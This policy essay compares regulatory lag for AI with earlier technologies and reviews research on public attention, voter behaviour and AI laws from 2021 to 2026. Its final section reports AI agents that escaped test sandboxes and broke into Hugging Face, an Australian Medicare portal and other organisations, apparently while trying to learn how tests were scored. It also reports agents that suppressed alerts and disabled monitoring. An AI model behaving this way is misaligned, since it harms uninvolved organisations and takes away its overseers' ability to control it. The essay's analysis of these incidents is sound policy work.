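Most writing on regulatory lag compares technologies instead of countries. In June 2013 the essayist Gwern Branwen compiled notes on how long Western governments had taken to respond to new technologies, hoping to learn how they might respond to AI. For example, telephone hackers discovered how to cheat the American network in the mid-1960s, but Congress did not pass its main law against computer hacking until 1986. He concluded that responses take years, and that AI could transform society over five years or more without meaningful political control.

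The notes were a reasonable start, but they cover a handful of mostly American cases and measure delays from different starting points. For example, high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, became possible in about 1998. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The stock market regulator published rules for pausing trade in individual shares 35 days later. The lag was about 12 years measured from when the technology became possible, but five weeks measured from the crash. The regulator could move that fast after the crash because Congress had given it the necessary powers long before.

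The dates below are for the United States. The "statute" column gives the first national law that restricted a technology or required its makers to disclose information. "Premarket control" means any requirement for official permission or registration before sale or use.

| Technology | First commercial use | First documented serious harm | First national statute | First premarket control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
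| Medicines | Before 1776 | Before 1900 | 1906 | 1938 |
| Pesticides | 1860s | By the 1920s | 1910 | 1947 |
| Aviation | 1914 | 1908 | 1926 | 1927 |
| Nuclear power | 1957 | 1961 | 1946 | 1954 |
| Genetically modified crops | 1994 | None shown to health; costly contamination in 2000 | 2016 (labels) | 1987 |
| AI | 1980 | 2018 | 2025 (intimate deepfakes) | None for AI in general |

Nearly every cell in the table involves a choice. The harm listed for nuclear power is an accident that killed three men at a small military reactor, because no commercial plant had hurt anyone by then. Vaccines and serums needed a licence from 1902, long before other medicines did. Pesticides had to be registered from 1947, but regulators could not use registration to block a sale until 1964.

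Any single figure for regulatory lag, and any argument based on it, depends largely on the starting date chosen. In aviation, the first statute came 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, 18 years after the first passenger's death and 12 years after the first scheduled airline. For AI, the lag is 45 years if counted from 1980, when the computer maker DEC began using a program to configure its customers' orders. It is seven years if counted from 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and two and a half if counted from the release of ChatGPT.

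Premarket control came sooner for later technologies, and this pattern doesn't depend much on these choices. Control came more than 160 years after the first sale of medicines, about 80 years after the first pesticides and 13 years after the first airline. For reactors and modified crops, it came before commercial use. Marchant's claim that the gap between technology and law is growing would lead one to expect the opposite. The most likely reason for the pattern is that agencies and statutes were already in place when later technologies arrived. AI is an exception, though some AI products, such as software for reading medical scans, need approval under older laws.

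### The lie detector

Writers tend to choose technologies that governments ended up regulating heavily, which makes regulation look more likely than it is. The polygraph helps correct that impression. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student in Berkeley, California, tested his version in 1921 on the residents of a boarding house where a diamond had gone missing. His police chief hoped the machine would make the force look more scientific.

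Employers kept using the polygraph long after judges had rejected it, even though the Office of Technology Assessment found only limited scientific evidence in 1983 that the tests worked. Issues in Science and Technology calls this the "unchecked propagation" of an unreliable technology.

In 1988, 67 years after Larson's first case and five years after the critical report, Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants. Government agencies were exempt, and many still use lie detectors.

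Employers' use of polygraphs escaped scrutiny for so long because an applicant who failed might never learn that the test was the reason for her rejection, and could hardly prove that she would have been an honest employee. Mistaken fingerprint matches are more visible. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked an Oregon lawyer to the Madrid train bombings, and expert reviews of fingerprint methods followed. Employers who use AI to reject job applicants could escape scrutiny for as long as polygraph users did, because the people they wrongly turn away are just as unlikely to learn why.

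### What an analogy can prove

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and found 43 that also made recommendations. Some cover the first years after the discovery of fission, when physicists argued about whether to keep their results secret. Others draw on nuclear strategy. Under one proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rival states would deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the computers needed for it. Many concern treaties and international bodies, especially the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. The newest works are on domestic safety rules, such as making developers show in advance that a risk is below an agreed threshold.

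Most of these writers know that AI and nuclear technology are very different. AI is mostly software, which inspectors can't weigh or detect with a Geiger counter. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the first reactors and bombs. AI also changes faster. After Hiroshima, everyone could see that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

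Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can serve as a warning. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that rivals will reject any AI treaty that locks in one country's lead. An analogy can also widen the range of options people are willing to discuss. American officials seriously proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, so a similar proposal for AI chips is at least not absurd. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

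This defence works for coming up with ideas but not for testing them, because no comparison can fail if good and bad matches both count as lessons. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or recommending anything, so the review is not a fair sample of opinion on whether the analogy helps.

Some of the scholars she reviews raise deeper problems themselves. There was only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with a fairer Baruch Plan to see whether the Soviet Union would have signed. Adding medicines, crops and aircraft to the comparison helps less than it seems to, because the same few governments regulated all of them and used lessons from one in regulating the next.

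A single case can refute a sweeping claim, as the early reactor licences refute the idea that democracies never act before people die. But we cannot estimate a rate from a handful of famous cases, such as the chance that a legislature will act in time on the next technology.

### Is AI faster than its predecessors?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is not spreading much faster than earlier technologies did, at least in the ways that matter most. If it were, all these precedents would be less relevant. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, and argue that the last step limits how fast AI spreads. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign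 their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals, banks and courts have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, including safety rules and the fear of being sued.

Narayanan and Kapoor also class electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They argue that these effects will unfold over decades, which gives governments time to use familiar tools.

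Figures on use give mixed evidence of how fast AI is spreading. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found in an August 2024 survey that almost 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only about 20% three years after the first mass-market model. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most people used AI so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers were also expensive, while people can use a chatbot on a phone they already own.

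By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems each week. In some countries more than half of the population used them, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably under 10% did. Over about a year, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete had grown from those that take a human under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour, and the best models have improved a great deal since.

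So Narayanan and Kapoor seem wrong about casual use, which spread unusually fast, but may well be right about deeper changes inside organisations. User counts cannot settle the second question, because they treat a person who asks for a recipe once a week the same as a company that lets AI agents run its payroll. Their argument is also weaker for upgrades than for first adoption. A hospital may take years to connect its first AI system to its work, but the next model can then arrive overnight through the same connection, with no new building and perhaps no new decision. They could fairly answer that staff still have to learn what the new model is good for.

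Slow adoption gives governments more time only for harms that grow with adoption. Mass unemployment could not happen before most employers had taken up AI, and biased hiring software does more damage as more companies buy it. Loss of control might require only one sufficiently capable system with access to the wrong computers, possibly inside the company that built it. The time available to prevent that depends on how fast capabilities improve, which cannot be estimated from the decades that factories took to adopt electric motors.

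## Experiments and surveys on attention to present and future harm

Some critics think loss of control and other longer-run risks of AI already get too much attention. Experiments and surveys can test part of that complaint and offer evidence on whether voters would reward a government for preventing something that has never happened.

### The case that doom is a distraction

In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Weeks later an editorial in the journal Nature told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reprints the editorial's two reasons. The first is that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race each other, which brings tech companies investment and weakens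 the arguments for regulating them. The second is that such talk lets a fairly uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, while other communities have no say.

Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argued more bluntly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real dangers are existing ones, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that will "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Part of their case was that language models cannot reason. That is now hard to defend, but their claim about attention does not depend on it. Bender was still making a similar argument in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting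 with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) disputes the Nature editorial. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. A critic would need to be extremely confident to dismiss the risk from AI, and Price doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to justify such confidence. He wants governments to address both present harms and longer-run risks, though he accepts that time and money are finite.

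Price's argument is a reason to give extreme risks some attention. It cannot show whether doing so takes attention away from people already suffering harm, because that depends on how the public, legislators and funders behave.

### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction hypothesis on the public. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they put their predictions on record before collecting the data.

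One group of participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a few opening lines. A second group saw five about its immediate dangers, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants in the first study then rated AI's capability to cause various harms. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so participants in the second study rated separately how likely the harms were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. Participants in the third study rated all three. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with seeing no headlines.

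| Outcome (scale) | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | Not measured | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | Not measured | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

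A p-value is the chance of finding an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the p-values in the table are adjusted upwards for the number of tests.

The existential headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harm, and in the first study they raised it. The only real support for the distraction hypothesis is the 0.42 fall in concern in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study was larger and found a slight rise. Its figures imply a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a small fall in concern remains possible, but a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely.

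People were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. Even after reading about existential threats, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect people's opinions in the short term, but weaker evidence of how years of news coverage affect them. Separate ratings also let people express more concern about all the harms at once. The first two studies also asked participants to rank harms, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the separate ratings.

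### Legislators, funders and the press

A committee that spends a morning discussing extinction has less time for hiring software. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on legislators, foundations or newspaper editors, the people Hanna and Bender have most reason to worry about. The limited evidence on these groups comes mostly from counting what they did after the burst of publicity in 2023.

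Legislators remained interested in present harms in 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that members of Congress proposed 181 AI bills that year, up from 88 in 2022. State legislators introduced 191, more than five times as many as the year before, and passed 14. Many of the new state laws dealt with existing uses of AI, such as automated profiling and deepfakes in political advertising. President Biden's executive order that October included both safety standards and protections for citizens and workers.

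The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers, and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. They may have been right, but this division of work meant that heads of government spent less of the summit on present harms.

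Some funders gave more to groups working on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on present harms.

None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT had drawn attention to AI of every kind, so present harms could have gained money and bills but still received less than they would have without that talk. Extreme risks might equally have taken attention from subjects unrelated to AI. Researchers could learn more by studying time and space that are hard to expand, such as a committee's hearing days or a newspaper's front page. They could also send briefings on extreme risks to randomly chosen legislators and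 record which bills those legislators later worked on.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Even a government that gives its full attention to both present and future harms may gain little politically from preventing a future disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined the political rewards of American spending on natural disasters. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, but only $195 million a year on preparedness.

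The study compared each of about 3,100 counties with itself across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better where disaster spending had risen. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote. By another calculation, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

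Yet preparedness appeared to be excellent value. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms, which cost about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage in the next term by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. That is a saving of about $7 for each dollar spent. The benefits continue in later terms, and after allowing for interest and wear, Healy and Malhotra estimated the total saving at about $15 per dollar, though statistical uncertainty means it could be anywhere from roughly $3 to $27. They also warn that this is an average, and that the next project might save less.

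The study gives little support to the idea, suggested by the word "myopic" in its title, that voters care only about the short term. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term. Relief money paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore care less about whether the government spends before or after a disaster than about whether it pays them directly, which AI regulation would not do.

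*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) is the main challenge to this account. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after interest in Covid had faded. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Even in the most sceptical groups, such as people who distrust government, a majority preferred prevention.

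They also described hypothetical governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief. In real elections between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of the 11 state referendums on preparing for natural disasters, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. With only 11 disaster referendums, that gap amounts to less than one referendum.

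Both studies may be right. Survey respondents knew what each imaginary governor had done, whereas real voters seldom hear about a flood barrier unless it fails. Gilens and colleagues think this lack of information explains why preparedness earns no votes. Politicians may also misjudge their constituents. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment on state legislators and the public, the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the legislators wrongly believed people cared more about relief.

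If so, a government could win some credit for prevention by publicising it. That would be harder with loss of control over AI than with floods. People in a river town can remember the last flood and see the new barrier, but nobody can point to a loss of control that a safety rule prevented. AI also has companies lobbying on its behalf, which floods do not.

### Support for a rule, and the weight voters give it

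Americans have wanted more control over AI for several years. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 400 registered voters and 120 AI researchers rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Voters thought the risks more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. Both groups thought existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. The researchers may not be typical of their field, since only 1.5% of the 8,000 people invited took part.

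The newest polls show a similar mood. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults hold that view. A month earlier, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported that half of voters in a different poll did. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, wanted more regulation, up six percentage points from December 2025. Only 12% wanted less. Just before the November midterm elections, Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reported bipartisan distrust of big technology companies.

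Most people do not seem to see present and future harms as competing priorities. According to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. However, respondents did not have to choose between the two, which makes it easier to call both a priority.

The polls are less consistent about who should do the regulating. Over half of the voters in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey preferred treaties, international bodies and non-governmental organisations. Navigator Research found that trust was highest in independent experts outside government and the industry. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Someone could favour all three, and the most popular answer depends partly on which options a pollster offers.

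A voter can also support a rule without caring much about it. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still rank it behind issues like inflation and the economy. In Navigator's figures, 66% want more regulation and 12% want less. If 3% of the first group and 20% of the second would change their vote over the issue, a politician who backed regulation could gain about 2% of the electorate and lose 2.4%. These switching rates are invented, but they show how a large majority can lose to a small minority that cares more.

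*From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper by the Centre for Future Generations and two other organisations, describes a test of different messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper recommends campaigning on everyday harms to build demand for wider controls on AI. This almost reverses the distraction hypothesis, since concern about present harms would build support for protection against future ones. But such campaigns may lead only to laws about jobs or children, such as a retraining scheme or an age limit for chatbots, which would do little to prevent a loss of control.

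### What surveys can say about institutions

Surveys are most useful for finding misunderstandings and gaps that institutions could fix. If legislators underestimate support for prevention, better polling might change their minds. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. But a more basic difficulty was that 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any within the next few years. Cambridge officials had not planned to regulate genetic engineering either when they faced a dispute over it in 1976, but they could appoint a board and give it several months to learn.

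Polls can also show whether a government has its citizens' consent, which was one of the meanings of keeping pace, but they are a poor guide to what a law should contain. Among the local officials, 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules and 52% favoured checking hiring software for bias, though either could count as support for "regulation". A member of the public who wants more regulation might be thinking of labels on deepfakes or a ban on larger models.

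Surveys also cannot show whether an agency has enough engineers, or whether legislators will hold firm once an industry objects. Polls in 1977 might well have found that most Americans did not want penicillin in the feed of healthy animals, but those results would not have shown that Congress would stop the FDA from acting.

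## AI lawmaking and the response to AI incidents, 2021 to 2026

Most voters tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI, and by the middle of 2026 the European Union, South Korea and several American states had passed laws specific to AI. That summer, two leading AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations. The break-ins apparently injured nobody, so they offer a rare chance to see how democracies respond to a warning well short of a disaster.

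### More attention than legislation

*Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) reports that 1,889 legislative proceedings in 75 countries and territories mentioned AI in 2024, more than nine times as many as in 2016. US congressional committee reports mentioned AI 136 times in 2023 and 2024, 84% more than in the previous two years.

Only 39 of the 114 countries surveyed enacted at least one law related to AI between 2016 and 2024. Members of the US Congress proposed 221 AI bills in 2024 but passed very few. State legislatures enacted 131 AI laws that year, up from one in 2016, and about 100 more in the first half of 2025.

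Counts like these are a poor measure of how much anyone is regulating, and the contents of the laws are more informative. A one-page law on deepfakes in election adverts adds as much to the total as the EU's AI Act, and some of the laws promote AI without restricting it.

### Europe rewrites a law halfway through

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on April 21, 2021, would have banned a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and imposed duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. It defined AI by listing techniques in an annex that the Commission could later amend. According to Bar-Siman-Tov, the list left out generative AI because EU policymakers were not yet thinking about it. The European Parliament rejected the list, and the final Act defines AI by what a system does, a definition that should go out of date more slowly.

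General-purpose models were harder to fit in because they have no single use to classify. In November 2021, national governments discussed a draft article that would have largely exempted them. A year later, days after ChatGPT appeared, the governments agreed that some of the high-risk duties should apply to these models. Parliament added its own duties in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving the most capable models to codes of conduct, partly to protect their own AI companies.

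Negotiators settled on two tiers of rules in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce any serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

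The EU's AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It was also under pressure from businesses and the Trump administration. The EU postponed the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

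As a result, the Commission's original rules, which mostly address present harms, will apply last. The rules on frontier models, which negotiators added midway, already apply. People turned down for jobs by biased hiring software will not have the Act's main protection until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law.

The number of organisations affected explains this more simply than the distraction hypothesis does. The high-risk rules affect thousands of companies, hospitals and public bodies, all of which would have had to prepare. The strictest rules on general-purpose models affect perhaps a dozen developers, so there were fewer people to object and there was less preparation to do.

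For a year, no one could enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Faisal (2026) notes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### Congress leaves most of it to the states

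Congress has passed one significant law restricting AI. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. Only two members of the House voted against the act. The victims were identifiable, many were teenagers, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the practice.

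Congress has not passed broader bills. Since 2019 members have repeatedly introduced versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to check automated decisions for bias. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models for federal testing before deployment.

Presidents can act faster than Congress, but their rules don't last as long. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

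Congress has also argued about whether to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In May 2025 the House voted to block most state AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that 50 sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and slow the country in its competition with China. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. That autumn its supporters tried to attach a similar one to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general replied in a letter that states must be able to use existing laws and write new ones, particularly to protect children (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

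Congress left the measure out of the defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal any state law by itself, but companies now have to guess which laws will survive when they decide how much to spend on compliance.

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate frontier models. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

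A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026. Large frontier developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline and will apply from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

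South Korea took a broader approach. Its National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024. The Act sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and loan decisions, requires labels on AI-generated content, and makes developers of the largest models manage the risks those models pose. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

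The table shows how long each law took. Where its main duties started later than the law itself, both dates appear.

| Law | Proposed | In force | Months from proposal | Mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 (general-purpose duties August 2025, most high-risk duties December 2027) | 39 (51 and 79) | Both |
| US Take It Down Act | June 2024 | May 2025 (platform duties May 2026) | 11 (23) | Present harms |
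| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Mid-2024 | January 2026 | About 20 | Both |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | Longer-run risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | Longer-run risks |

These times depend on the starting point as much as they did with older technologies. California's 12 months become 23 if counted from the bill Newsom vetoed, and South Korea's 20 months become more than five years if counted from the first AI bill there, in 2020. The table also contains only bills that passed. With those caveats, narrow laws seem to have moved faster than broad ones, and legislators passed laws about longer-run risks before a disaster. They had done the same for nuclear reactors, but the reactor laws required a licence, while the AI laws mostly require developers to write down what they are doing.

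### A break-in, a report and a lawsuit

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

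These incidents were milder than what experts mean by loss of control, because the companies were able to stop the agents. But they supply some of the evidence that Uuk and colleagues found missing when they reviewed laboratory studies. The agents were being tested, but they broke into real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

In August METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The report was an unusually quick and detailed public account of an accident, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission kept unwelcome test results from Congress. But METR has no legal powers, and OpenAI did not have to change its practices in response.

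California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack, which he later called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He sued the company on November 16, less than four months after the company disclosed it. Bonta says that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that the danger to the public makes the company a "public nuisance", and he wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026).

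The complaint covers the July attack and also cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a later company paper that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says that since July it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

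OpenAI has a point. If Bonta wins, the court's order will bind only OpenAI, whereas a statute would bind its competitors too. Companies may also publish less about their mistakes if their own reports become evidence against them. But a prosecutor who ignored a company's published admissions would be giving it credit for honesty without acting on what it disclosed.

Public nuisance is a centuries-old doctrine that American states have used against polluters and makers of lead paint. California also has a modern law on frontier AI, SB 53, but under it a loss of control is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Legislators wrote SB 53 in 2025 with catastrophes in mind, and a break-in that hurt nobody fits its definitions poorly, so the older, vaguer law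 may turn out to be more useful.

The state's case will probably be slow. Alain Vizcay Osorio waited about two years for permission to continue a lawsuit over one wrongful arrest, and the state's case is far more complicated. But the state can demand internal documents before any ruling, and injured patients have used lawsuits in a similar way to uncover evidence that drug regulators never saw.

State attorneys general are also suing over present harms. On June 1, 2026, Florida announced what it called the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Florida accuses the company and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. According to Boone, at least eight states had sued OpenAI by November over claims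 that its chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children. These cases were well under way when California sued over the escaped agents, so concern about one kind of harm has evidently not stopped states from pursuing the other.

### Australia finds out three months late

The Australian incident began earlier than the attack on Hugging Face but became public later. An OpenAI agent that someone had asked to research medical spending broke into a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of who knew about the breach and when, based on documents tabled in parliament. The table adds the later announcements to this timeline.

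| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing past agent activity |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours later |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal had a weakness |
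| September 19 | By now the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| November 10 | The government announces plans for an AI regulator |

Albanese's announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took the remaining 14. A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's, if it covered a case like this, would have cut the delay by about 26 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run.

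The direct harm was small. When Albanese revealed the breach, he said officials did not believe anyone had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also criticised the government. Officials had good procedures for attacks by criminals and foreign states, but these were not designed for an AI agent that did something nobody had told it to do. Technical staff treated the case as an ordinary website weakness, so no one considered early on what it meant for policy.

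The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any existing Australian law. This uncertainty is a fairly good argument for a new law.

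So far these are only plans. Under the recommendations, officials would "consider" mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test advanced models. The Atomic Energy Commission faced the same difficulty in the 1960s, with ample legal powers but too few engineers.

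Australia has no AI safety law, unlike the EU and South Korea, though Albanese called it a "first mover". Its AI laws were already due from 2027, and by late September officials were considering adding mandatory breach reports, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 followed a similar pattern, in which a shocking event strengthened an existing bill.

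### The Commission's first case

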